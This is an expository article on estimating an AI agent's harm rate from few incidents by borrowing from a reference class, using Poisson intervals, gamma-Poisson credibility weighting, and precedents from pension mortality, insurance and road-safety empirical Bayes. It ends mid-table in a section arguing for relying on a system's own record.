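# Estimating an AI system's harm rate from few incidents by borrowing from a reference class

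## Rates, exposure and shrinkage

The harm rate of an AI system is the expected number of harmful failures per unit of use, such as a task, a conversation or a mile. It is hard to estimate when failures are rare, because a count of three incidents, or none, is compatible with very different rates. One remedy is to borrow from a reference class, which is a group of other systems, people or earlier versions with a longer record. The analyst starts with the class's rate and adjusts it as far as the system's own few incidents warrant.

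Actuaries borrow from a reference class to estimate death rates in small pension funds. In *Analyzing Pension Fund Mortality with Gaussian Processes in a Sub Population Framework*, de Melo, Ludkovski and Targino (2025) studied two Brazilian company funds. The larger had 4,113 male pensioners aged 60 to 89 in 2018, with between zero and seven deaths at each age. They multiplied the national death rate by an estimated factor, the deflator, which is about one half for these pensioners. In their fuller models, the deflator varies smoothly with age or year under a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For AI systems, the three main alternatives to this method are to trust the system's own record alone, to borrow from other systems only in proportion to their similarity, or to measure failures by testing instead of waiting for them. The choice depends largely on whether the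 system resembles its reference class closely enough for the class's rate to be informative.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Three incidents would be a bad record over two thousand tasks but a very good one over two billion. The difference is exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Demographers measure exposure in person-years. In *Bayesian small area demography*, a study of death rates among New Zealand's Māori population, someone who spends nine months of a year in the country contributes 0.75 person-years. Unlike a probability, a rate per unit of exposure can exceed 1. The death rate of Māori men aged 99 exceeded 1 in 2012–2014 because there were more deaths in that group than (approximate) person-years lived.

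The same study separates the observed rate from the underlying one. If no six-year-old dies in a given year, the observed death rate at six is zero, but the risk of dying at six presumably is not. An AI system's harm rate is also an underlying rate. It can't be observed directly, and dividing incidents by exposure gives only an estimate, which is poor when counts are small. Although the study covers 9,170 deaths, its direct estimates for young children are highly erratic because so few of them die.

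Dividing by exposure is not enough, because two identical rates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* gives an example. In 2013, 2 of Ellenville Regional Hospital's 42 pneumonia patients died, a death rate 2.31 times the 2.06% expected for such patients. A hospital with exactly the expected mortality would lose two or more out of 42 in 21.4% of years, so the result is unremarkable. A hypothetical hospital with 20 deaths among 420 patients has the same ratio, but chance alone would produce 20 or more deaths in only 0.057% of years.

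A hypothetical AI agent has had 3 incidents in 2 million tasks, a raw rate of 1.5 per million. Its reference class, say other agents doing similar work, has a rate of 4 per million, and the class is large enough to treat that figure as exact. The expected count is the reference rate times the agent's exposure, so 4 per million × 2 million tasks = 8 incidents. The agent had 3, which is 0.375 times the expected count. It may be safer than its class, or it may have been lucky.

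### The Poisson model and the exact interval

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. It rests on two assumptions, that incidents occur independently of one another and that they occur at a constant rate. If the harm rate is λ and the exposure is T, the mean count is μ = λT, and the probability of exactly n incidents is

P(n) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, μ, so the standard deviation is √μ, or 1/√μ as a fraction of the mean. That fraction is 10% when 100 incidents are expected and about 58% when 3 are.

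If the agent were exactly like its class, μ would be 8 and the probability of three or fewer incidents would be 4.2%. Drug-safety staff make the same comparison for reported side effects. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculating the probability of the observed number of cases from the background rate and the exposure, using the Poisson distribution when exposure is in patient-years. A probability of 4.2% suggests that the agent has a lower rate than its class, but an analyst who checked thirty agents with the same rate as the class would expect about one to have a record this good.

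An interval gives more information than a single probability. Garwood's classic exact interval contains every mean that is reasonably consistent with the observed count, n. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the mean at which a count of n or more has probability 2.5%, and the upper limit is the mean at which a count of n or fewer has probability 2.5%. For n = 3, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing by 2 million tasks gives a harm rate between 0.31 and 4.38 per million. The upper limit is about fourteen times the lower, and the interval includes the reference rate of 4 per million.

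Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compared this interval with its many competitors and recommended it. Over many repetitions, at least 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true mean, whatever that mean is. The percentage is often higher than 95%, and the intervals are wider than necessary. Porter stresses that such an interval describes a measurement and does not assign a 95% probability to this agent's harm rate lying between 0.31 and 4.38. Anyone who wants a probability for the harm rate itself, for instance to decide whether to keep the agent running, needs a prior distribution, and Porter advises such readers to "resort to Bayesian methods".

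### The rule of three

With no incidents, the lower limit on the rate is zero, so only the upper limit matters. If the expected number of incidents is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% at μ = 3.00. So after zero incidents in T units of exposure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T, which is called the rule of three. The two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its upper limit is 3.69/T. An agent with no incidents in 2 million tasks could still have a harm rate of 1.5 per million, the same as the raw rate of the agent with three incidents.

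Medicine has used the rule of three for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to use it, because they may assume a technique is safe when no patient has yet been harmed, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two questions about any report of zero events: how many patients the researchers followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three addresses only the first question, so it treats an incident that nobody noticed as one that did not happen.

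The upper limit is also a bad substitute for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance for companies is to use the rule when assigning a frequency to a side effect that first appeared after a drug went on sale. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had the side effect, the rule gives a frequency of 1 in 100 however rare the effect really is, so it overstates the frequency of some side effects.

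### The gamma-Poisson update

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the data come in, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each possible value. The product, rescaled to sum to 1, is the posterior. Here the unknown is the deflator r = e^θ, the factor by which the reference rate is multiplied to get the agent's rate. If r = 1, the agent has the same harm rate as its class, and if r = 0.5, it has half that rate.

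A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. Gamma(a, b) has a density proportional to r^(a−1) e^(−br), a mean of a/b and a variance of a/b². As de Melo and colleagues recount, Hardy and Panjer introduced the deflator approach in 1998 with a Gamma(c, c) prior. This prior's mean is 1, so before any data the fund's expected mortality equals the reference population's. Its variance is 1/c, so a larger c expresses a stronger expectation that the two are alike. If c = 4, the deflator has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 95% of the prior probability lies between 0.27 and 2.19.

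The update takes three steps.

1. The prior density is proportional to r^(4−1) e^(−4r), that is, r³ e^(−4r).
2. Given r, the mean count is 8r. The Poisson probability of 3 incidents is e^(−8r) (8r)³ / 3!, and the part that depends on r is r³ e^(−8r).
3. Multiplying the two gives r⁶ e^(−12r). This is the shape of a gamma density with a − 1 = 6 and b = 12, so the posterior is Gamma(7, 12).

In general, updating a Gamma(c, c) prior on n incidents, where E were expected, gives a Gamma(c + n, c + E) posterior. A prior is called conjugate when the posterior has the same form, as it does here. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives the same result for repeated counts with equal exposure.

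The posterior mean is 7/12, or 0.58, and multiplying it by the reference rate of 4 gives 2.3 incidents per million tasks. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.94 to 4.35 per million, while the exact interval runs from 0.31 to 4.38. Although the two intervals have different meanings, comparing them shows that borrowing from the class triples the lower limit and barely changes the upper one. Very low harm rates are therefore less credible, but the agent could still be about as harmful as its class.

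The choice of prior matters most when the count is zero. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. The assessment starts from a flat prior, which treats every rate from zero upwards as equally credible, and gives the estimate (n + 1)/T. (The paper prints the second parameter of the gamma posterior as 1, but it has to be T to give this mean.) In the worked example, 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure give 0.0005 failures per hour. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, adds half an incident instead of a whole one. The estimates for the AI agent, in incidents per million tasks, are as follows.

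| Estimate | No incidents | Three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate, n/T | 0 | 1.5 |
| Jeffreys prior, (n + ½)/T | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Flat prior, (n + 1)/T | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gamma(4,4) prior on the deflator | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The two default priors give nearly the same figure with three incidents, but with none they differ by a factor of two, and nothing in the data favours either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection to supposedly neutral priors and recommends putting what one knows into the prior. It also warns that using 95% upper bounds to be cautious can backfire when they enter a later forecast or decision. The objection has force, but the Gamma(4,4) prior gives the highest figure in both columns, which is an improvement only if the reference class is a guide to the agent.

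### The credibility weight

The posterior mean is a weighted average. Rearranging (c + n)/(c + E) gives

posterior mean = [E/(E + c)] × (n/E) + [c/(E + c)] × 1

The first bracket is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the system's own record. For the agent it is 8/(8 + 4), or two thirds. The agent's estimated ratio is therefore two thirds of its own ratio of 0.375 plus one third of the class's value of 1, which is 0.58. Its estimated rate is two thirds of 1.5 plus one third of 4, which is 2.3. Shrinkage is this movement of an estimate from the system's own record towards the class's value.

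The formula also gives c a concrete meaning. Sosa and colleagues note that a conjugate prior behaves like a set of past observations. At the reference rate, the class would have four incidents in 1 million tasks, so a Gamma(4,4) prior is equivalent to having already watched the agent for 1 million tasks and recorded 4 incidents. Adding these to the real record gives 7 incidents in 3 million tasks, or 2.3 per million again. The four added incidents are hypothetical and express how closely the members of the class resemble each other. A reader who finds four too many or too few can change c. With c = 1 the estimate is 1.8 per million, and with c = 16 it is 3.2.

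The credibility weight depends on the expected count E, not on the actual number of incidents. An agent with no incidents in 2 million tasks has the same weight of two thirds, because a clean record over that much exposure is also evidence. As exposure grows, the weight approaches 1 and the reference class's influence on the estimate approaches zero. After 20 million tasks, the weight would be 80/84, or 95%.

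The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann showed in 1967 that weights of this kind follow from means and variances alone, without the gamma assumption. To choose c, an analyst can use the statistician Herbert Robbins's 1956 proposal to estimate the prior from many parallel cases. If the harm rates of comparable agents have a standard deviation of half their mean, after allowing for the Poisson scatter in each agent's count, then the variance 1/c is 0.25 and c is 4. With only two or three comparable agents, there is little data to estimate c from, so its value is mostly judgement.

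### Overdispersion

Real counts often vary more than the Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. One faulty update can cause several incidents in a week, so the incidents aren't independent, and a change in how people use the system can alter the rate. If incidents always came in pairs, for example, a mean count of 8 would consist of 4 expected pairs, and the variance would be 16 instead of 8.

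The standard replacement for the Poisson distribution is the negative binomial, a count distribution with a second parameter for the extra variance. It follows from the gamma-Poisson model. When an analyst knows only that an agent belongs to the class, both the deflator and the count are uncertain, and averaging the Poisson distribution over a Gamma(c, c) prior on the deflator gives a negative binomial with mean E and variance E + E²/c. Here the variance is 8 + 64/4 = 24, of which 8 comes from chance and 16 from uncertainty about the agent's deflator.

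de Melo and colleagues use the negative binomial in a different form, with mean μ and variance μ(1 + ω). At ω = 0 it reduces to the Poisson, and at ω = 0.2 the variance is 20% larger than the mean. They apply it within each cell (one age in one year) on top of the uncertain deflator, so ω stands for variation that remains even when the deflator is known. The two forms behave differently as exposure grows. In the first, the standard deviation never falls below a fixed share of the mean, because more use of other agents does not reveal what this one is like. In the second, the share shrinks towards zero, as it does for a Poisson count.

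For most of their models they found ω to be around 0.2, and for one they report a 90% interval from 0.03 to 0.47. They conclude that the death counts are not Poisson, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their prior for ω excludes zero, so no interval could have contained zero. They also point out that the posterior probability of ω exceeding 0.05 is above 90%, but under their prior it was already 96%. The fund's data are compatible with very little overdispersion.

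Even moderate overdispersion matters when a system has few incidents. The chance that an agent exactly like its class would have three or fewer incidents is 4.2% under the Poisson model, 5.7% with ω = 0.2 and 11.3% with ω = 1. Under Bühlmann's approach, the credibility weight becomes E/(E + c(1 + ω)), so the agent's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.63 with ω = 0.2 and to 0.50 with ω = 1. The weight falls because three clustered incidents provide less evidence than three independent ones, so the estimate should stay closer to the class rate.

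### Exchangeability

All of this assumes that the class is relevant to the agent. It is relevant if the agent and the other members are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, an analyst has no reason to think one member likelier than another to have a high rate. For example, ten agents are exchangeable for an analyst who would make the same forecasts however their names were reassigned. Formally, the joint probability distribution of their harm rates λ₁, …, λ₁₀ stays the same under every relabelling of the agents.

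Exchangeability allows the agents' rates to differ. The analyst also does not treat the rates as independent, since learning that nine agents have high rates is a reason to expect a high rate from the tenth. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that, for a group that could be extended without limit, exchangeability amounts to treating each member as an independent draw from one common, unknown distribution. The gamma prior represents that distribution. Its mean is 1 because the analyst knows of no reason for the agent to differ from the class in either direction, and its spread is the spread among the members.

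Shrinkage can reduce error even without assuming exchangeability. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when you estimate three or more means from normally distributed data, you can do better than reporting each sample average separately. Shrinking the averages together lowers the total expected squared error, whatever the true means are. But this guarantee applies only to the total, so a system far from the rest can get a worse estimate than its own record would have given. A regulator or operator usually cares about one particular system, and only exchangeability gives a reason to expect that it is not far from the rest.

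Suppose the developer knows from the outset that the agent can make payments and that the others in the class cannot. Swapping the labels now changes the forecast, and a prior with mean 1 no longer reflects what the developer knows. The usual fix is to change the prior's mean. Brazilian pension-fund members are much better off than the general population, so de Melo and colleagues give their log-deflator θ a prior mean of −0.5, which corresponds to about 61% of national mortality. If the developer thinks that access to payments doubles the harm rate, a Gamma(4,2) prior, with mean 2, is a reasonable replacement. The same three incidents then give a posterior of Gamma(7,10) and an estimate of 2.8 per million instead of 2.3. The doubling is a guess, and three incidents are too few to check it.

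## The case for borrowing from a reference class

Death rates among a company's pensioners differ from those in a national table, but they follow largely the same patterns, rising with age and falling over the years. A pension fund with a few dozen deaths a year has too few for actuaries to estimate these patterns well, but enough to estimate the ratio of its actual deaths to the number the table predicts. Actuaries therefore take the patterns from the table and estimate the ratio from the fund's own deaths. An AI developer could do the same with a table of other agents' failures by type of task.

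### From one ratio to a curve

Hardy and Panjer (1998), in *A Credibility Approach to Mortality Risk*, estimated one such ratio for each of 19 Canadian life insurers. Canadian rules required every insurer to state a best estimate of its future mortality, with a safety margin on top. For each insurer, they divided the claims of six to nine years by the claims that a standard table predicted. They then shrank this raw ratio, X, towards the industry average, M:

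estimated ratio = Z × X + (1 − Z) × M, where Z = P/(P + κ)

P is the insurer's total expected claims, so the credibility weight Z grows with the size of the record. The constant κ is the year-to-year variance of an insurer's results, scaled to one unit of expected claims, divided by the variance of the true ratios across insurers. κ is large when single years are erratic or when insurers are much alike, and in both cases the industry average should get more weight.

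The weights ranged from 0.29 to 0.94, and the estimated ratios from 0.80 to 1.18. The weights and estimates imply that the insurer with a weight of 0.29 had claims about 16% above the table, but its estimate was only 5% above.

The results also show how similar the insurers were. The squared standard error of each estimate is (1 − Z) times the variance between insurers, and the published errors imply a variance of about 0.013, or a standard deviation of 0.11. In the gamma-Poisson model of the previous section, that variance corresponds to c of about 78, compared with the c = 4 assumed for the hypothetical AI agent. With c = 78, the agent's own record would make up 9% of its estimate instead of two thirds. The standard table already accounted for sex and smoking, two large reasons for insurers to differ, and the 19 records were long enough to confirm that the remaining differences were small.

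de Melo and colleagues credit this paper with the Gamma(c, c) prior, but it contains no gamma prior. Hardy and Panjer used Bühlmann–Straub credibility, which extends Bühlmann's weights to members with unequal exposure and needs only means and variances. For Poisson counts, the two routes lead to the same formula, with c in the place of κ. They also rescaled each year's claims so that the industry as a whole matched the table. Without that step, a year that was bad for everyone would have looked like 19 insurers getting worse separately.

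A single ratio implies the same discount at every age, but pensioners of 62 and 88 may differ from the public by different amounts. The review by de Melo and colleagues describes several attempts to relax this assumption. In 2012, Olivieri and Pitacco gave each age its own deflator and gamma prior. The gamma-Poisson update is then repeated separately at every age, so the estimates jump from one age to the next. Suppose the expected count is two deaths at 68 and two at 69, and the fund records none and four. With c = 4, the estimated deflators are 0.67 and 1.33, which implies an implausible doubling of pensioners' risk relative to the public between 68 and 69.

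In 2015, Tomas and Planchet used a locally weighted fit to smooth the ratio across ages and years. In 2017, van Berkum, Antonio and Vellekoop linked the ages with an autoregression, θ(x) = μ + ρθ(x − 1) + noise, in which each age's log-deflator θ depends on the previous one. When ρ is near 1, neighbouring ages stay close together. Gaussian processes entered mortality modelling in 2018, and de Melo, Ludkovski and Targino used one to model the deflator in a 2025 preprint, published in a journal in 2026. Gaussian processes are still fairly new to actuaries, and Ludkovski (2026), in *Gaussian process models in actuarial science*, describes their main uses, such as longevity modelling and the valuation of insurance contracts, as "emerging".

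### The model line by line

The version whose deflator varies by age has six lines. The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and T is exposure, as before.

n(x, t) ~ NegBin(e^(θ(x)) · m(x, t) · T(x, t), ω)

θ(·) ~ GP(−0.5, k)

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2φ²)

ω ~ Normal(0, 1²), positive values only

σ² ~ Normal(0.5, 0.5²), positive values only

φ ~ Normal(4, 4²), positive values only

The first line models n, the number of deaths in the cell for age x and year t, as negative binomial with variance (1 + ω) times the mean. The table's death rate m times the exposure T gives the expected count, and e^(θ(x)) scales it to the fund. The model treats the table's rates as fixed, so any error in them passes into the estimate without widening the interval. This is a mild assumption for a national table, but less so at the oldest ages, where Brazil's statistics institute fits a smooth exponential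 curve to ages 60 to 80 and de Melo and colleagues extended that curve to 89.

The second line makes the log-deflator a Gaussian process, so the values of θ at any set of ages have a joint normal distribution, with a mean of −0.5 at every age. Changing this mean to −0.2 hardly alters the results for the larger fund, apart from small shifts below age 65 and above 85, where there is less data.

The third line, the squared-exponential kernel, gives the covariance between the deflators at two ages, which depends only on how far apart the ages are. At a length-scale φ of 5.5 years, the correlation is 0.98 between ages one year apart, 0.66 at five years, 0.19 at ten and almost zero at twenty. If an analyst learned that θ at age 70 was exactly −1 (a deflator of 0.37), the expected θ at 75 would move from −0.5 to −0.83 (a deflator of 0.44), but at 80 only to −0.60. Deaths at one age therefore inform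 the estimates at nearby ages but barely change those at distant ones.

Constant and separate deflators are the two extremes of this model. When φ is very large, the deflators for all ages rise and fall together, so the curve is nearly constant, and when φ is tiny, each age's deflator varies independently. The autoregressive model is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel that produces more jagged curves.

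The last three lines are priors. Half of the prior for ω lies below 0.67, which favours modest overdispersion but permits much more. σ controls how far the curve can deviate from −0.5. With negative values excluded, the prior for φ has a mean of 5.2 years and 90% of its probability between 0.6 and 10.9 years.

de Melo and colleagues wanted these priors to be comparable across their models, and calculate a prior variance of 0.5 for θ in both the autoregressive and the Gaussian-process version. Neither figure is right. The autoregressive model's variance is 0.5², or 0.25, and the Gaussian process's averages about 0.64 because σ² cannot be negative. The smooth model therefore starts with more freedom than the models it competes with, which slightly muddies the comparison.

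The posterior has no simple formula, so they sample from it with Stan, a standard program for Bayesian models. A run takes about half an hour on an ordinary processor. For a deflator that varies by calendar year, they replace θ(x) with θ(t) and leave the rest unchanged.

### The two Brazilian funds

The larger fund covers about 14,000 people and has about 100 deaths a year. In 2018, the number of men at each age ranged from 5 near age 90 to 250 near age 70. The smaller fund had 1,499 male pensioners aged 60 to 89 in 2019, of whom 39 died, an average of 1.3 deaths per year of age. Both funds serve office workers with medium to high incomes. The main comparison covers 2013 to 2019 and leaves out the two pandemic years that followed, when deaths jumped.

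It also leaves out women, who make up about a third of the pensioners. At most ages no women died in a given year, and de Melo and colleagues judged the data unsuitable for fitting or checking the models. They describe the method as suited to exposures between about 1,000 and 100,000, provided there is "a minimum data richness" for the smoothing. The previous section's hypothetical agent, with three incidents in its record, is well short of that. Three incidents are enough to estimate a constant deflator roughly, but not to estimate the shape of a curve.

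For the larger fund, the constant deflator lies mostly between 0.37 and 0.61. The paper gives two central values, 49% of national mortality in the introduction and a θ of −0.50, or 61%, in an appendix. The smaller fund's deflator is about 0.75, a large difference given that both funds serve the same kind of employee in the same country. A developer should expect at least as much variation among AI agents with similar descriptions.

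In the larger fund, the deflator also seems to vary with age. The largest and smallest estimates of θ differ by more than 0.5, which makes one deflator at least 1.65 times the other. When each age has a separate deflator, the estimates jump from one age to the next, most visibly between 68 and 69. The Gaussian process removes the jumps and gives much narrower intervals in the middle of the age range. It does less well at the edges. Its estimated death rates fall between ages 85 and 90, which is implausible, although the intervals there are wide enough to include a rise. In the smaller fund, the curve is almost flat.

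The estimated length-scale is 5.5 years, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 10.1. The prior's 90% range was 0.6 to 10.9, so the data ruled out very short length-scales and changed little else. The estimate for the deflator that varies by calendar year is 5.1 years, practically the same as the prior mean. Six years of deaths were too few to determine how fast the deflator changes, so the smoothness in that model is mostly an assumption.

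### What the scores support

To compare the models, de Melo and colleagues left out one year at a time, fitted each model to the other six, and scored its predictions for the missing year. For each age, they took the probability the model had assigned to the actual number of deaths. The log-score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better.

| Model | Larger fund | Smaller fund |
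|---|---|---|
| One constant deflator | 1.428 | 1.2560 |
| Separate deflator for each age | 1.433 | 1.2792 |
| Autoregressive deflator by age | 1.422 | 1.2673 |
| Gaussian-process deflator by age | 1.425 | 1.2642 |
| Autoregressive deflator by year | 1.452 | 1.2593 |
| Gaussian-process deflator by year | 1.440 | 1.2557 |
| No reference table, age only | 1.413 | 1.2608 |
| No reference table, age and year | 1.428 | 1.2638 |

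In the larger fund, the constant deflator scores better than three of the other seven models and ties with a fourth, so the paper's claim that every other model "vastly outperformed" it is wrong. It trails the Gaussian-process deflator by 0.003 per cell. Over 210 cells (30 ages in each of 7 years), that adds up to about 0.63, which means the Gaussian process assigned the observed deaths about 1.9 times the probability that the constant did. One more year of data could easily reverse their order.

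In the smaller fund, the Gaussian-process deflator by year scores best, but it beats the constant deflator by only 0.0003 per cell, a factor of 1.07 over all the cells. The Gaussian-process deflator by age does worse than the constant. A second scoring rule, based on cumulative probabilities, gives similar results in both funds. The evidence that a smooth deflator predicts better than a constant one is therefore weak, and the best choice of variable differs between the two funds. An analyst with data on even fewer deaths would have little reason to start with anything but a constant deflator.

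In the larger fund, the model with the best score used no reference table, which fits the case for borrowing less well. In this model, the logarithm of the death rate rises linearly with age, as Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825, and a Gaussian process accounts for departures from the line. Over all the cells, it assigned the observed deaths about 12 times the probability that the Gaussian-process deflator by age did. It also beat that deflator in the smaller fund, where the constant deflator beat both.

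The model depends slightly on the national table, because de Melo and colleagues set the prior means for the line's height and slope by fitting a line to that table and lowering it by 0.5. Those priors are wide, so the fund's deaths would largely override them. More importantly, the model borrows Gompertz's rule, which is supported by two centuries of data on other people's deaths. An agent's developer has no comparably well-established law for how failure rates vary across tasks, so a model without a reference class would have less support than this one did.

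The errors of the undeflated tables are better evidence for borrowing. With no deflator, the national table missed the number of deaths at each age by 1.61 on average, while most of the fitted models missed by about 1.01. A single constant accounts for nearly all of that improvement. de Melo and colleagues also tried a table based on customers of Brazilian insurers, whose mortality is closer to the pensioners', and it missed by 1.11 with no deflator. Choosing a closer reference class therefore reduced the error by more than four fifths as much as estimating a deflator did. For an AI system with too few incidents to estimate a deflator well, the choice of reference class may matter more than the deflator.

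The table is also valuable for forecasting, which this test hardly measures. When the missing year is 2016, the model is fitted to data that include 2015 and 2017 and only has to fill the gap, but a fund has to predict deaths decades ahead. The larger fund's death rates were falling by more than 7% a year, against 1.6% for the country, and the model fitted to age and year without a table projects that fall forward. Over twenty years, that would cut death rates by almost four fifths. The winning model avoids this only by assuming no change over time. A deflator by age gives a more believable forecast because it combines the fund's own level with the national trend.

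### Hauer's method for road safety

The strongest precedent outside mortality comes from road engineering. Engineers must decide which sites to rebuild, even though a site may have only a few crashes a year. According to *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), a set of university lecture notes, researchers in England introduced the empirical Bayes method for this problem in 1981, and Ezra Hauer refined it in the following years. "Empirical" refers to Robbins's idea of estimating the prior from many parallel cases, in this case similar sites. The method is now in the US Highway Safety Manual, and state transport departments use it routinely.

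Hauer's paper *Empirical Bayes approach to the estimation of "unsafety"* (1992) distinguishes two kinds of clue to how unsafe something is, its traits and its accident record. For a road, the traits include traffic and geometry. Engineers use them in a safety performance function, an equation fitted to many sites that predicts the number of crashes. This prediction, μ, plays the part of the expected count. Because it comes from a regression, engineers need not find a large group of nearly identical sites, since the equation adjusts for differences in the traits it includes. If y is the number of crashes observed, the estimate is

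estimate = w × μ + (1 − w) × y, where w = c/(c + μ)

This is the credibility formula again, with 1 − w as the weight on the site's own record. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of crash rates in Ohio, works through an example. A one-mile stretch of rural road has a predicted 4 crashes a year and an observed 12, and c is 5. The weight on the prediction is 5/9, and the estimate is about 7.5 crashes a year. (The gamma prior printed in the paper would give 10.7. The prior that matches the formula is a Gamma(c, c) prior on the ratio of the site's rate to the predicted one.)

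Hauer's method also corrects for regression to the mean. Engineers usually treat sites that have just had many crashes. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) explains that an unusually high count would probably be followed by a lower one even without treatment, so a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the benefit. Suppose engineers install new signs on the rural road, and it has 8 crashes the next year. That is a third fewer than the earlier count of 12, but no reduction from the estimate of 7.5.

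The same bias affects any developer who patches an agent because it had a bad month. Part of that month's high count was probably bad luck, so the next month would tend to be better with or without the patch. Comparing the later count with an estimate shrunk toward the reference rate removes most of this error, provided that the reference rate suits the agent. An analyst using only the agent's own record would need a long run of earlier months to do the same.

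Road data also provide a much larger test of partial borrowing than the two pension funds. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* uses data on 408,304 road segments in Ohio and 2.9 million crashes. Its model groups roads into seven classes, from interstates to local roads, and gives each class its own parameters while shrinking them towards a common mean. It predicted crashes better than a model that treats all the classes as one, by a total of 4,780 units of log-score (standard error 225). If that total covers the roughly 120,000 segments used in the fit, the improvement is about 0.04 per segment, over ten times the gap between the constant and Gaussian-process deflators in the larger pension fund. The comparison supports letting groups differ, but it does not include a model that estimates each class using only its own data.

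Another criticism in the study is that Hauer's method holds some quantities fixed. Traffic volume was missing for 69% of segments. In a simulation with a similar share missing, filling in the volumes first and then estimating how crashes rise with traffic gave an exponent of 0.39, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value of 0.70. Estimating the volumes and the crash rates together gave 0.70. An AI developer who estimates missing usage figures and then treats them as known could make a similar mistake without noticing.

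*Crash Frequency Models Part 2* mentions a more basic objection. The analyst counts a site's crashes twice, once when fitting the safety performance function and again in the site's own estimate. This barely matters with 400,000 segments, because no single segment has much influence on the equation, but it matters a good deal with five AI agents, since each would supply about a fifth of the evidence for its own prior. The analyst can avoid the problem by fitting the reference rate without the agent in question, or by estimating everything in one model.

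Engineers have also used the method for new designs. In *Empirical Bayes Estimates of Development Reliability for One Shot Devices*, Quigley, Bedford and Walls consider devices that can be used only once and have evolved from earlier designs. Before a new design has any data, they estimate its reliability from the earlier designs' records, and they adjust the estimate as sparse test results arrive. A new version of an AI model presents the same problem, since it follows earlier versions but starts with little data of its own.

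All of these applications need a reference rate. FHWA's *University Conducting HSIP Project Evaluations Using Empirical Bayes* reports that researchers in Wisconsin intended to use Hauer's method to evaluate road projects. The state had crash records for its own sites, but it had no safety performance functions, which are equations for estimating how many crashes to expect.

### The model for an AI system

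Neither Hardy and Panjer nor de Melo and colleagues apply their methods to a language model or any other AI system. Their data come from insurers and pension funds. The model is nevertheless easy to write for an AI agent. Let k be a type of task and t a month:

n(k, t) ~ NegBin(e^(θ(t)) · m(k) · T(k, t), ω)

θ(·) ~ GP(0, σ² exp(−(t − t′)² / 2φ²))

Here n is the number of incidents, T is the number of tasks of type k that the agent performed in month t, and m(k) is the reference class's harm rate for those tasks. The deflator changes smoothly from month to month and applies equally to all types of task, as in the pension model with a deflator by year. The prior mean of 0 corresponds to a typical deflator of 1, so the agent's harm rate starts out similar to its class's. The priors for ω, σ² and φ complete the model.

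The table of rates m(k) is useful even if the deflator is a constant, because it adjusts for what the agent does. Suppose that agents in the reference class have 2 incidents per million tasks when they only read files and 10 per million when they also change them. An agent with 1.5 million tasks of the first type and 0.5 million of the second has an expected count of 3 + 5 = 8. The hypothetical agent in the previous section had these totals, and its 3 incidents were 0.375 times its expected count. A second agent with 3 incidents in 2 million tasks, all read-only, has an expected count of 4 and a ratio of 0.75. The two agents have the same raw rate, but with the Gamma(4, 4) prior, the first agent's estimated deflator is 0.58 and the second's is 0.88, so the second has a worse record for the work it does.

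A table for AI agents would be much less certain than a national mortality table. If a rate m(k) is estimated from 40 incidents, its standard error is about 16% even under the Poisson model, and with 5 incidents it is about 45%. The pension model would treat such a rate as exact. A developer should instead give each m(k) its own distribution, or fit the reference class and the agent together, as the Ohio study did for traffic volumes and crash rates.

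The prior mean also needs more care. The pension model's value of −0.5 came partly from a rough estimate of the deflators themselves, which was possible because the funds had enough deaths. Three incidents are too few for such an estimate, so an agent's developer has to justify any value other than 0 with outside evidence, such as the effect of a particular safeguard on other agents.

The harm rate plausibly changes smoothly over time while an agent stays the same and only its users change. But it can jump overnight when the developer releases a new version, and the kernel would average across the jump because the weeks on either side are close in time. One solution is to add a separate term for each version, with a prior based on how much earlier releases changed the rate. Six years of pension deaths could barely inform the length-scale φ, so three incidents will not be enough to estimate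 it. The developer would need to estimate φ from other agents with longer records or fix it by judgement.

Letting the deflator vary by type of task is even harder because types of task, unlike ages, have no natural order. Before a Gaussian process can share information between writing code, answering customers and booking travel, somebody has to decide how similar those tasks are.

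## The case for relying on the system's own record

Reliability engineers have long doubted that anyone can measure how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask whether building a program that lands an aircraft is similar to building one that controls it throughout the flight, and if so, how similar. They argue that borrowing evidence from past products requires a convincing measure of similarity, and that none exists. In their view, nobody can know that complex software is extremely reliable until it has run for a very long time.

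Borrowing from past products can go wrong in two ways. There may be too few of them to give a good estimate, or the new product may differ from all of them in some important way. More data on past products reduces only the first error, which can be large by itself. Suppose a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the eleventh will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance that it won't be is far too high for software that flies an aircraft.

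### How much failure-free operation a claim needs

An assessor who refuses to borrow from a reference class can still use the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, the assessor needs a failure-free exposure of 3 divided by that limit.

| Limit to be shown | Failure-free exposure needed |
|---|---|
| 4 incidents per million tasks (the hypothetical agent's class) | 750,000 tasks |
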